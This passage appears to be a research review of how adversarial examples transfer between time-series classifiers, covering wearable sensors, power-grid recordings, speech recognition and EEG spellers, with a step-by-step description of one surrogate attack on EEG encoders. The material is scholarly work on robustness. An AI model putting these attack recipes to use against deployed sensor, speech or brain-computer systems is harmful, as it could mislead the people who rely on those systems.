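The team doesn't say whether these are percentage points or percentages of the original accuracy. They are almost certainly points, because the fall of 56.7 on Beef matches 17 of the 30 test series, and no whole number of series makes up 56.7% of any smaller total that ResNet could have labelled correctly.

The FCN's loss of accuracy was 88 per cent of ResNet's under FGSM but only 75 per cent under BIM. These ratios are rough, because a proper baseline would attack the FCN with its own gradients. Still, BIM reduced accuracy by 13.7 points more than FGSM on ResNet but by only 4.6 points more on the FCN, which suggests that BIM's extra steps partly exploit features specific to ResNet.

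ResNet and the FCN are also similar, since both are convolutional. In the *TSFool* experiments, the same altered series fooled recurrent networks only 19.5 per cent of the time.

### One neural network against five other learners

Sah and Ghasemzadeh tried a wider range of targets in 2020, using accelerometer data from three datasets:

- UCI: 30 people with a phone at the waist performed six activities in a laboratory (10,299 windows).
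- MHEALTH: ten people with sensors on the chest, wrist and ankle performed 12 activities outside the laboratory, of which the researchers kept 11 (5,133 windows).
- Daily Log: seven people carried a phone and a watch through their ordinary day (16,434 windows).

Each window holds 128 time points, or 2.56 seconds. Sah and Ghasemzadeh computed 45 statistical features from each window to give every learner the same kind of input. The attacks changed each feature by up to a quarter of its range (ε = 0.5) but left the original measurements unchanged.

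The surrogate was a small neural network, and all six models were trained on the same data. The table gives percentage success scores on UCI. The last column shows how often BIM produced the chosen label "sitting".

| Model | Clean error | FGSM | BIM | Carlini-Wagner | BIM, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network (surrogate) | 18.0 | 94.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 99.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 20.9 | 81.4 | 86.3 | 7.1 | 27.6 |
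| Decision tree | 27.1 | 85.9 | 86.0 | 43.7 | 25.0 |
| Random forest | 15.2 | 86.6 | 89.8 | 30.4 | 41.6 |
| Logistic regression | 23.5 | 86.6 | 84.1 | 15.2 | 40.0 |
| Support vector classifier | 23.6 | 85.9 | 84.8 | 7.6 | 35.0 |

Random guessing among six activities would be wrong about 83 per cent of the time, so FGSM and BIM made all five targets roughly as bad as guessing. The targets are different kinds of learners, so their similar results may be due more to the large perturbation budget than to a shared weakness.

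The Carlini-Wagner examples, which stop just past the surrogate's boundary, fooled the surrogate every time but nearest neighbour only 7.1 per cent of the time. The decision tree was an exception, fooled 43.7 per cent of the time. It labelled every training window correctly but only 73 per cent of the test windows, so it had probably cut the feature space into many small regions. A small change can easily move an input from one such region into another.

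Targeted attacks transferred much less well, and on Daily Log they almost never did. BIM made the surrogate classify 92.3 per cent of windows as "sitting", but no other model did so for more than 6.1 per cent, and the support vector classifier did so for only 0.09 per cent. In untargeted attacks on Daily Log, fitting the surrogate too closely also reduced transfer. BIM beat FGSM on the surrogate (89.4 against 78.1 per cent), but FGSM beat BIM on all five targets, including the random forest (74.2 against 55.3 per cent).

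Sah and Ghasemzadeh suspect that noise in the unfiltered everyday recordings leads each learner to different rules. This is plausible, but the datasets differ in too many ways to test it.

They also tested transfer in the opposite direction on UCI. Examples made on the decision tree fooled that tree about 40 per cent of the time and did poorly on the other models. For nearest neighbour, they ran FGSM on a smooth substitute for the neighbour rule. Those examples fooled all six models, with success scores between 77.4 and 89.8 per cent.

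They advise developers to prefer nearest-neighbour classifiers and decision trees, which they consider more robust. Their results support this only for targeted attacks. For every untargeted attack they tried on Daily Log, the decision tree was the easiest of the five targets to fool.

All these rates may overstate what someone with access to the sensor could do. The attack changes each feature separately, so the altered combination may not match any possible movement of the wrist or waist. For instance, if two of the features were a window's average and maximum, the attack could push the average above the maximum.

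### Five networks on power-grid data

Cheng and colleagues attacked the measurements themselves. They used 1,204 12-second recordings from the western United States grid in 2016 and 2017, labelled from utility logs as line events, generator events, oscillations or normal operation. Each recording is a block of numbers arranged by time, sensor and quantity (active power, reactive power, voltage and frequency), so networks designed for images can process it much like a picture. The researchers trained five such networks.

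The table gives the percentage of FGSM examples that each target misclassified. The diagonal is white-box.

| Surrogate | VGG13 | MobileNetV2 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | 87.0 | 11.0 | 17.4 | 17.4 | 20.1 |
| MobileNetV2 | 6.8 | 97.5 | 8.9 | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 13.5 | 12.8 | 95.4 | 10.3 | 19.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 22.8 | 39.3 | 32.3 | 100.0 | 61.3 |
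| ResNet-50 | 13.5 | 22.2 | 14.7 | 40.4 | 94.6 |

The 20 off-diagonal entries average 20.4 per cent, and only three exceed 35 per cent. Two of those three are for transfer between the two ResNets, which fits the idea that related networks share weaknesses.

Transfer depends strongly on direction. Examples made on ResNet-18 fooled MobileNetV2 39.3 per cent of the time, but those made on MobileNetV2 fooled ResNet-18 only 10.6 per cent of the time. Nearly all the rates equal a whole number of recordings divided by 483, so these two correspond to 190 and 51 recordings. Their 95 per cent intervals are 35 to 44 per cent and 8 to 14 per cent. The choice of test recordings can't explain the gap, but retraining the networks might change the figures.

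ResNet-18 was the best surrogate for every target, so Cheng and colleagues made a favourable choice when they built their hybrid attack on it. It is the smaller of the two ResNets, and Demontis and colleagues found that simpler surrogates usually work better. But MobileNetV2 is also lightweight and was the worst surrogate for every target but one, so size alone doesn't predict how well a surrogate works.

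Cheng and colleagues also tested the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly moves an input towards the nearest decision boundary. Across the 20 pairings of different classifiers, Carlini-Wagner averaged 16.0 per cent and DeepFool 27.3 per cent. DeepFool beat FGSM in 17 of these pairings, which is surprising because it looks for a small change, but its changes may have been larger than those of FGSM.

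The lowest transfer rates may mostly reflect mistakes that the classifier also makes on unaltered recordings. VGG13 misclassified 33 of the recordings altered to attack MobileNetV2 with FGSM, and also 33 of those altered with Carlini-Wagner. Two such different attacks would be unlikely to produce the same count unless VGG13 already misclassified most of these recordings before they were altered.

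### Own gradients, borrowed gradients and no gradients

Kroll (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Time-Series Classification*, a bachelor's thesis, compared these kinds of attack on 128 UCR datasets, with ε = 0.1. The targets were three self-supervised models. Each has an encoder that learns to summarise series without using their labels, and a separate classifier (a support vector machine) that learns to label the summaries:

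- Series2Vec learns to predict how similar two series are.
- TS2Vec learns to give a time point the same summary in differently cropped and masked copies of a series.
- TS-TCC compares weakly and strongly distorted copies and also predicts what comes next.

Kroll trained surrogates on 15 per cent of each dataset's training series, which the target never used. This left some surrogates with very little data. GunPoint, for example, has only 50 training series, so its surrogates had seven or eight.

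The last attack in the table uses no gradients. It sends the reserved series to the target and uses differential evolution to find one change that alters as many of the returned labels as possible. Kroll then added that change to every test series. The figures are average falls in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Attack | Series2Vec | TS2Vec | TS-TCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, target's own gradients | 8.1 | 5.7 | 7.8 |
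| BIM, target's own gradients | 15.9 | 5.7 | 5.4 |
| PGD, target's own gradients | 20.5 | 5.5 | 13.5 |
| PGD through a Series2Vec surrogate | 9.1 | 5.1 | 11.2 |
| PGD through a TS2Vec surrogate | 10.9 | 5.7 | 13.4 |
| PGD through a TS-TCC surrogate | 10.7 | 6.1 | 14.1 |
| Differential evolution | 21.6 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

Kroll concludes that TS2Vec is the most robust of the three classifiers because of the way it learns, since every attack lowered its score by only 5 or 6 points. But seven very different attacks all did the same small amount of damage, so the attacks may simply be weak, and the thesis includes no random-noise control to test this. Attacks with full access to TS2Vec's gradients did no more damage than attacks that used a surrogate trained on a very small part of the data. Li and colleagues fooled TS2Vec on 65.3 per cent of series with another gradient attack, though perhaps with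 larger changes to the series.

The other columns have similar problems. On Series2Vec, applying the same change to every series did slightly more damage than PGD, which tailors the change to each series. On TS-TCC, BIM did less damage than FGSM, and PGD did slightly more damage with another TS-TCC model's gradients than with the target's own. Kroll suspects that TS-TCC's gradients are misleading, so attacks that follow them get stuck. If so, the white-box results understate how vulnerable the model is, and a surrogate can help even an attacker who has the target's gradients.

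The thesis also describes transfer between the models as symmetric, meaning that A loses about the same share of its accuracy to examples made on B as B loses to examples made on A. This is roughly true of Series2Vec and TS-TCC (14.5 and 16.7 per cent). It isn't true of TS2Vec, which loses 8.0 per cent to examples made on TS-TCC, while TS-TCC loses 19.9 per cent to examples made on TS2Vec. In the table, the choice of surrogate made little difference for any one target. A surrogate of the target's own type wasn't reliably better, and for Series2Vec it was the worst of the three.

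### Transfer between attention models

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* tests transfer between two independently trained transformers on LowVar, a synthetic dataset. Each transformer has its own explainer, a second model that marks the time points behind a prediction. The attack, TSEF, is designed to change the label while keeping the explanation close to a chosen one. TSEF transferred better than PGD in both directions, on labels and explanations.

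*Attention-based Adversarial Robust Distillation in Radio Signal Classifications for Low-Power IoT Devices* (2025) attacks a transformer that classifies radio signals. The two surrogates are transformers with different patch sizes, layer widths and numbers of layers. The study reports good transfer from them, although the target had been trained to resist attacks. Both studies stay within one family of models, so they provide little evidence about transfer when the attacker guesses the wrong family. In the BlackTreeS experiments, where the attacker used a local substitute, only 6.8 per cent of targeted attacks on an attention model succeeded.

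Transfer can depend as much on the attack method as on the models. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* reports that its own method, using perturbations crafted on a surrogate, did nearly twice as much damage as the second-best attack. The targets were forecasting models, but the result suggests that experiments using standard attacks such as FGSM and PGD may understate transfer between classifiers too.

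None of these experiments targets ROCKET or HIVE-COTE 2.0. The closest comparison is the random forest on motion data, which also uses computed features. FGSM fooled it 86.6 per cent of the time on UCI, but that attack could set the features directly. An attacker facing ROCKET would have to change the series itself, and the thousands of filter responses computed from it might not change in the way the attack needs.

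### Do time series transfer less than images?

Cheng and colleagues conclude that transfer is weaker between grid classifiers than between image classifiers, where it "can exceed 60%". They cite no source for that figure. They also compare the best case for image attacks with the average for grid attacks, and their own best pair also exceeds 60%.

The figure for images depends heavily on the attack. Wang, Ge and colleagues used ResNet-50 to make adversarial examples with ε = 16/255 and tested them on other networks. The table gives the percentage of altered images that each network misclassified, including any it would have misclassified without the alteration. ViT and Swin are transformers.

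| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 49.2 | 54.6 | 48.2 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 |
| Iterative FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 |
| Iterative FGSM with momentum | 99.9 | 57.9 | 53.4 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 |
| MEF | 99.3 | 95.3 | 94.1 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 |

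Plain iterative FGSM has a success rate below 40 per cent on every other network, and 7.5 per cent on ViT. MEF and OPS do much better because they were designed to transfer. MEF searches for inputs around which the surrogate's loss stays high, and OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly disturbed copies of the image. Cheng and colleagues transferred only basic attacks between grid classifiers, so comparing their results with those of image attacks such as MEF and OPS would confuse the effect of the data with the effect of the method.

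With the same attack and similar networks, adversarial examples transferred more often on images than on grid recordings. FGSM examples made on ResNet-50 fooled MobileNetV2 on 22.2 per cent of grid recordings and 48.2 per cent of photographs. For the VGG networks, the figures are 13.5 and 54.6 per cent. This is better evidence for the claim than the 60 per cent figure, but it is convincing only if the budgets were comparable.

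The image and time-series budgets are hard to compare. The image budget is about 6 per cent of the range from black to white. Pixels in ImageNet photographs have a standard deviation of roughly 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, so this budget is about 0.28 standard deviations, nearly three times the 0.1 that Ismail Fawaz and colleagues allowed. Cheng and colleagues state no budget for their transfer results.

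Even if the budgets were equal in standard deviations, the attacks wouldn't be equally strong, because an attacker can change about 1,000 times as many values in a photograph as in a GunPoint series. The attacks also differed in strength in the white-box tests, where FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 94.6 per cent of grid recordings but only 49.2 per cent of photographs.

Results also differ between time-series studies. On the UCR archive, the FCN lost 75 to 88 per cent as much accuracy as the ResNet surrogate. On the grid, the average rate for transferred FGSM examples was about a fifth of the average white-box rate. For photographs, the same ratio, averaged over the seven undefended targets, is about a fifth with iterative FGSM and nearly three fifths with FGSM. These ratios are based on different measures, but they give no reason to assume that attacks on time series as a whole transfer less than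 attacks on images. The relationship between the surrogate and the target probably matters more than the type of data. The small number of grid recordings may also matter, because networks trained on few examples can easily learn different decision boundaries.

Transfer can also depend strongly on direction in experiments outside the grid. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) found that, for every attack it tested, adversarial images made on Inception-v3 fooled a ViT much less often than those made on the ViT fooled Inception-v3.

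A fairer comparison would set the budget separately for each kind of data, so that a white-box attack on the target succeeds equally often on each, say 90 per cent of the time. Researchers could then transfer examples between the same pairs of architectures, using the same attack and excluding inputs that the target already misclassifies.

### Speech recognition

Speech is also a time series, and for years attacks on speech recognition seemed hardly to transfer. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *Recent improvements of ASR models in the face of adversarial attacks*, cite earlier experiments on DeepSpeech2, a speech-to-text network. Targeted adversarial examples made on one copy of the network failed on another, even when the copies differed only in the random seed used for training.

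Olivier and Raj tested newer models on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech. They measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference text. It can exceed 100 per cent if the model adds many words. For untargeted PGD, the reference is what the speaker said, so a high rate means the attack succeeded. The targeted Carlini-Wagner attack is scored against the sentence the attacker chose, so a low rate means success.

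| Surrogate | Target | Target's clean error | Untargeted PGD | Targeted Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer encoder | LSTM | 5.0 | 14.1 | 95.8 |
| LSTM encoder | Transformer | 4.1 | 34.3 | 108.0 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 base, 100 hours | 6.3 | 80.0 | 48.2 |
| wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | wav2vec 2.0 large | 2.9 | 45.9 | 91.4 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | wav2vec 2.0 base, 960 hours | 3.5 | 37.5 | 62.7 |

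The PGD noise had about 6 per cent of the amplitude of the speech (a signal-to-noise ratio of 25 decibels). It did some damage in every pairing, but targeted attacks transferred only between versions of wav2vec 2.0. Developers pretrain these models on unlabelled speech, then fine-tune them on the number of hours of transcribed speech shown. The two base versions started from the same pretrained weights, which would help examples to transfer. The large version has a different architecture and different starting weights, yet its examples transferred partly to the base version. Olivier and Raj therefore think that the pretraining itself makes the models more alike. They ran the targeted attacks on only 100 recordings, so the exact figures are uncertain.

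Shared starting weights had a much larger effect in *TransferBreaker* (Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues, October 2026), which attacked models fine-tuned from public ones. The researchers fine-tuned four public speech models, including two versions of OpenAI's Whisper, separately on Polish, Portuguese and Arabic. They computed untargeted attacks using only the public versions, without querying the fine-tuned ones. The average word error rate of the fine-tuned models rose from 16.4 to 92.6 per cent, and the rate under attack ranged from 68.4 to 110.0 per cent across the 12 combinations of model and language. The attacks could change a recording at any instant by at most about 4.5 per cent of its typical amplitude, less than half the limit of 0.1 standard deviations common on UCR data.

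Fine-tuning on as much as 1,000 hours of speech didn't remove the weakness. Ordinary adversarial fine-tuning reduced the average error under attack to 42.8 per cent. The team's own defence, which trains the model on adversarial examples made on the public version and on related ones, reduced it to 27.8 per cent. An attacker who knows this defence can apply it to a surrogate and attack that instead. For one Whisper model in Polish, this raised the error from 24.2 to 44.1 per cent.

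This kind of transfer is unusually easy because the attacker's surrogate is the model the target was fine-tuned from. It shows that keeping the fine-tuned weights secret gives little protection when the original weights are public. A developer who fine-tunes a public time-series model might well face the same problem.

Results on transcription don't carry over directly to classifiers that return one label. An untargeted attack has one chance to cause a mistake in a single label but a chance at every word of a transcript, and Whisper chooses each piece of text from more than 50,000 possibilities. A targeted attack is harder on a transcript because every word has to come out as the attacker wants. If each word of a ten-word sentence independently did so 90 per cent of the time, the whole sentence would be right only 35 per cent of the time. So the early failures on DeepSpeech2 don't imply that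 a time-series classifier is safe from transferred attacks, and a word error rate of 92.6 per cent doesn't mean that 92.6 per cent of labels would change.

Recognising single spoken commands is a closer parallel to time-series classification, since the model picks one of a few labels. Olivier and Raj cite an earlier analysis of such a model, which listed recurrent networks and a large vocabulary among the factors that limit transfer. Most time-series classifiers have few labels, so of these two factors only a recurrent network is likely to protect them. Adversarial examples made on ResNet had a low success rate on recurrent networks, which fits that analysis.

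## Transfer when the training data also differ

In most of the experiments so far, the surrogate and the target were trained on the same recordings, or on recordings that one team made with the same equipment. Someone who wants to fool a commercial fitness tracker can reasonably guess that the model is a convolutional network, but the maker's recordings are private.

Jalwana and colleagues found that sharing a training dataset inflates transfer scores for images, and it probably matters more for sensor data. A dog is recognizable in photographs from different cameras, but turning a watch to the inside of the wrist changes its accelerometer readings for the same walk, because the sensor records gravity as well as movement. People also walk differently, and devices differ in noise, sampling rate and filtering.

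### Other people and other body positions

Sah and Ghasemzadeh also ran three experiments in which the surrogate and the target learn from different data. In these, both models are the same small convolutional network, trained on raw accelerometer windows. In the first experiment, the surrogate learns from about half the people in a dataset and the target from the others. In the second, the two models learn from sensors on different parts of the body in MHEALTH, where the same ten people do the same activities.

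The table shows the target's accuracy on unaltered windows from the surrogate's data, then the attack results. All figures are percentages, and the attack results cover five attacks with ε from 0.1 to 0.9.

| Surrogate and target | Target's accuracy on the surrogate's data | Untargeted | Targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different people, UCI | 62.4 | high | failed |
| Different people, MHEALTH | 81.4 | high | low |
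| Different people, Daily Log | 34.1 | lower | 0 |
| Chest to ankle | 18.8 | 0 to 40 | almost 0 |
| Wrist to chest | 23.6 | up to above 90 | up to 80 |
| Ankle to wrist | 19.9 | up to 98 | 0 |

The first column shows how much the signal changes. The ankle model classifies 96.8 per cent of ankle windows correctly, but only 18.8 per cent of chest windows. Guessing at random among the 11 activities would be right about 9 per cent of the time.

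Sah and Ghasemzadeh conclude that attacks transfer well between nearby sensors, such as those on the wrist and chest, and poorly between distant ones. The targeted results fit this conclusion, but the untargeted ones don't, because transfer from ankle to wrist has the highest score of all even though the ankle is as far from the wrist as from the chest.

### Other datasets

In the third experiment, each model is trained on a different dataset. The preprint gives figures for two pairings and describes the third, MHEALTH to Daily Log, as very similar to the first. The 2024 journal version, *Adversarial Transferability in Embedded Sensor Systems* by Sah and Ghasemzadeh, gives figures for all three. These are the untargeted success scores on the target, in per cent.

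| Surrogate's data | Target's data | Attack | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI | MHEALTH | FGSM | 0.11 | 0.85 | 11.96 | 36.15 |
| UCI | MHEALTH | Carlini-Wagner | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Daily Log | UCI | FGSM | 11.80 | 27.88 | 51.20 | 82.52 |
| Daily Log | UCI | Carlini-Wagner | 5.47 | 5.59 | 5.84 | 6.01 |
| MHEALTH | Daily Log | FGSM | 24.35 | 30.84 | 30.60 | 31.25 |
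| MHEALTH | Daily Log | Carlini-Wagner | 12.58 | 12.41 | 12.66 | 13.14 |

At small budgets, the FGSM score for the third pairing is about 200 times as high as for the first. Targeted attacks scored zero in both of these pairings. From Daily Log to UCI they reached 11.7 per cent, but this looks like chance. At ε = 0.1, FGSM produced the label "sitting" on 0.43 per cent of windows on the surrogate and 11.51 per cent on the target. As ε grew from 0.1 to 0.9, BIM's score rose from 52 to 97 per cent on the surrogate but fell from 11.7 to 4.2 per cent on the target. If the attack had transferred, its score on the target should have risen too.

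### What the scores count

The ankle model mislabels 81 per cent of unaltered chest windows, so if every wrong answer counted as a success, a chest-to-ankle attack that had no effect would still score about 81 per cent. The reported scores range from 0 to 40 per cent, so Sah and Ghasemzadeh must have counted something else, although the preprint defines the score as misclassified samples divided by all samples.

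The journal version repeats the figures with a different definition. A success is now an altered sample whose label differs from the one given to the clean sample, and the score covers only samples that didn't already fool the target. The second condition doesn't fit the figures:

- The cross-dataset scores closely match whole numbers of windows out of 2,575 for UCI, 4,109 for Daily Log and 1,248 for MHEALTH. Each is a quarter of the surrogate's dataset, so the denominator appears to be a complete test set.
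- If only windows that the target first labelled correctly could count as successes, a score of 82.52 per cent would require the UCI model to be right on at least that share of Daily Log windows. A model trained on three of the Daily Log people was right on only 25 per cent of windows from the other four.

The scores are therefore most likely fooling rates (the share of all windows whose label changed), which would also explain the oddly low Carlini-Wagner score on the nearest-neighbour classifier.

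A fooling rate means little when the target model already misclassifies most of the data. The chest model is right on only 23.6 per cent of wrist windows, so at most 23.6 points of a fooling rate above 90 per cent can come from windows it had classified correctly. The rest come from windows that were already misclassified and changed to another label. The 82.52 per cent fooling rate from Daily Log to UCI is also close to the 83 per cent expected from choosing among the six labels at random. At ε = 0.9, the attack can move each measurement by up to 45 per cent of the full range, and again there is no random-noise control.

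The low scores are just as hard to interpret. From UCI to MHEALTH, 0.03 per cent is a single window and FGSM's 0.11 per cent is three. The target may have been robust to the attack, or it may have given nearly every unfamiliar window the same label with high confidence. The second explanation is plausible because each dataset is scaled separately to run from −1 to 1, so the same acceleration can have a different value in each.

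The experiments also altered the wrong recordings. The denominators show that the altered windows came from the surrogate's dataset, but someone attacking a chest monitor would alter the chest signal, even if the surrogate had been trained on wrist data. The natural test would compute the change on the wrist model, add it to chest recordings that the chest model labels correctly, and count how many the chest model then mislabels.

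Transfer is also harder to test when datasets have different classes. The three activity datasets share only walking, sitting, standing and climbing stairs, and a target can't correctly label an activity it never learned. ECG datasets have the same problem. *Interpretable RR Interval-Based ECG Rhythm Abnormality Detection*, which tests a classifier on a second dataset without attacking it, limits that test to two classes because the datasets' finer rhythm categories don't match.

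### Shared features as an explanation

Sah and Ghasemzadeh explain their results with the theory that models trained on similar data share fragile features. To test this, they compare the target's accuracy on the surrogate's clean data with the success of targeted BIM attacks, and report that the two are directly proportional.

Their other results make this doubtful. Targeted attacks mostly failed on the MHEALTH target, even though it correctly classifies 81.4 per cent of windows from the people in the surrogate's data. The chest model correctly classifies only 23.6 per cent of wrist windows, yet targeted attacks reached 80 per cent success. Clean accuracy may still indicate shared features, but it doesn't determine transfer.

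The same discussion covers attacks built on decision trees and nearest neighbours. One attack looks for the closest region of feature space where the tree gives a different label, and another follows the tree to a neighbouring leaf. All the models were trained on UCI data, so the results do not measure transfer between models trained on different data.

They advise developers to keep training data private and to personalise models to each user. Keeping the data private is sensible, though hard to support with these scores. They base the advice to personalise on the failure of targeted attacks to transfer between groups of people, but untargeted attacks did transfer between those groups, and they did not train a model for a single user.

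### Brain signals: another person or another method

Brain-signal studies, which use electroencephalography (EEG) to measure voltages on the scalp, offer better evidence because they alter the target person's own recordings. The review *Transfer Learning for EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2020) reported that studies of attacks in this field had mainly varied the model, not the person, device or task. *Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2024) again varied the model. Its filter, designed on one network, also lowered the accuracy of networks with different structures.

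Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested both kinds of transfer in *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, using two spellers, systems that let people type by looking at characters on a screen. In a P300 speller, rows and columns of letters flash in turn, and the brain responds about 250 to 500 milliseconds after a flash that includes the letter the user wants. In an SSVEP speller, 40 characters flicker at different rates, and the brain signal follows the rate of the character the user is looking at.

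The attack computes a fixed change from one person's recordings and adds it to new recordings to make the speller type a character the attacker chooses. The first two columns give the average success over eight people, in per cent. The P300 users were patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS).

| Speller | Original method, same person | Different method, same person | Original method, different person |
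|---|---|---|---|
| P300 | 55 | 38 | almost never |
| SSVEP | 80 | 97 | usually |

An attack on the P300 speller keeps about 70 per cent of its effect when the attacker has the person's recordings but the wrong classification method, and almost none when the attacker has the right method but someone else's recordings. This comparison may slightly understate how much the method matters, because both P300 classifiers use the same kind of spatial filter and end in a logistic regression. With two unrelated methods, the 38 per cent might well have been lower.

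On the SSVEP speller, the attack worked better against the second method than against the one it was designed for. The attack essentially adds a faint wave at the flicker rate of the character the attacker wants selected. A 13 Hz wave indicates the same character in anyone's signal, and a method that is better at detecting flicker rates may also be better at detecting the false one. The P300 attack has to imitate a response whose shape and timing probably vary from person to person, and it was also much more sensitive to small delays. This explanation is only a guess, because Zhang and colleagues leave the reason for the P300 result to later work.

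### A public encoder and 20 recordings per class

*SW-ProxyCE* (Cong, Liu and Wu, August 2026) attacks a newer kind of EEG classifier, which developers build by privately adapting a public encoder to their own task. The encoder is a network pretrained on many EEG recordings to turn a signal into a list of features. The attacker has the public encoder and a few labelled recordings for the same task, but can't query the private model.

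The encoder has no class labels, so the attack has to supply them:

1. It runs the labelled recordings through the encoder.
2. It rescales the features so that directions in which recordings of the same class vary a lot count for less.
3. It averages the rescaled features of each class c to get a prototype p_c.
4. It gives the recording under attack a score for each class, s_c(x) = cos(z(x), p_c), where z(x) is its list of rescaled features.
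5. It takes one FGSM step that raises the loss −log( exp(s_y) / Σ_c exp(s_c) ), where y is the correct label.

Because a few recordings give poor estimates of the variances, the rescaling in step 2 first moves each variance 40 per cent of the way towards the average. In one test with the encoder LaBraM, accuracy fell by 18.6 points without rescaling, 9.8 with ordinary rescaling and 24.4 with the adjusted version.

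Cong and colleagues tested three general-purpose encoders on imagined movements, emotions and epileptic seizures, with ε = 0.1 standard deviations and 20 labelled recordings per class. The table gives the average fall in balanced accuracy (the mean of the per-class accuracies), in percentage points.

| Attacker's labelled recordings | Only a new final layer trained | Whole network retrained |
|---|---|---|
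| From the person under attack | 36.5 | 19.1 |
| From other people in the same dataset | 27.0 | 8.9 |

The rows differ in the target's training data as well as the attacker's. In the first row, the target was also trained on data from the person under attack, so its accuracy usually started higher and could fall further. Still, these personalised models lost more accuracy than the general ones. Personalising a model does not protect it if the attacker has recordings of the same user.

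Random noise lowered accuracy by only 1.6 points on average across these cases, although LaBraM lost up to 17 points on emotions. An earlier attack that uses the same encoders but no labelled recordings lowered accuracy by 5.9 points, compared with 22.9 for the new one. Some of that gap must come from the method, but the new attack also works better with more data. On imagined movements, it lowered accuracy by an average of 20.1 points with 20 recordings per class and 30.3 with 100.

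In the hardest test, all the labelled recordings came from one person in a different movement dataset, recorded with different equipment and a different channel layout. With 74 recordings per class, the target's accuracy still fell by an average of 16.7 points. That is at least half the drop that a similar number of recordings from the target's own dataset would cause, so an attacker doesn't need the developer's data if a public dataset covers the same task.

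This attacker does know the exact weights the model started from. The attack also adds its change to the normalised input, after filtering. One of the seizure classifiers keeps only frequencies between 4 and 32 Hz from a signal sampled at 200 Hz. If the attacker had to alter the raw signal, that filter would remove most of a 100 Hz sawtooth, which changes direction at every sample.

### Getting data from the target or its users

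An attacker without similar recordings may be able to generate substitute data. *Active Learning for Black-Box Adversarial Attacks in EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019) describes an attack that generates artificial EEG signals near the target's decision boundary, sends them to the target and trains a surrogate on the outputs. Because this method requires querying the target, it doesn't help against a system that returns no output.

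In speaker recognition, an attacker can often record the person to be impersonated, and so have examples of the target class without the developer's data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, assume that the attacker has some recordings of that person, though not necessarily those used to train or set up the target system. Their adversarial voices transferred 34 to 68 per cent of the time between systems that differed in architecture, training data or settings, and to one commercial service. They transferred less well to that service's speaker-verification system.

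Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment on ECGs. It would be fairly easy to do with two public datasets that share a set of diagnoses.

### Architecture or similar data

The evidence suggests that similar training data usually help an attacker more than a matching architecture. The P300 speller is the clearest case. In the wearable experiments, FGSM at ε = 0.5 fooled five other kinds of classifier trained on the same UCI data more than 80 per cent of the time, but it changed only 12 per cent of labels when the same network was trained on MHEALTH. This comparison supports the same conclusion only weakly, because the first attack altered computed features and the second altered raw measurements from a dataset the target hadn't been trained on. Sah and Ghasemzadeh call the similarity of the datasets the main reason for transfer, but their experiments can't support a claim that strong.

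Architecture still affects transfer when the attacker has the training data. In the grid experiments, where all the networks shared their training data, FGSM examples from one ResNet fooled the other ResNet far more often than they fooled VGG13. Knowing the exact starting weights, as in the attack through public encoders, helps the attacker much more than knowing the architecture alone.

The kind of similarity that matters also depends on the application. An attacker can usually use anyone's recordings against an SSVEP speller, but seems to need the user's own against a P300 speller. For a movement sensor, the device's position on the body probably matters more than who wears it, judging by how far clean accuracy falls when each changes.

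None of these studies fully varies both the attacker's knowledge of the target's architecture and their knowledge of its training data. A direct test would train four surrogates for each target, one for each combination of right or wrong architecture and similar or dissimilar data, and use each to alter recordings that the target labels correctly. With random noise as a control, this test would measure how much each kind of knowledge helps the attack transfer.
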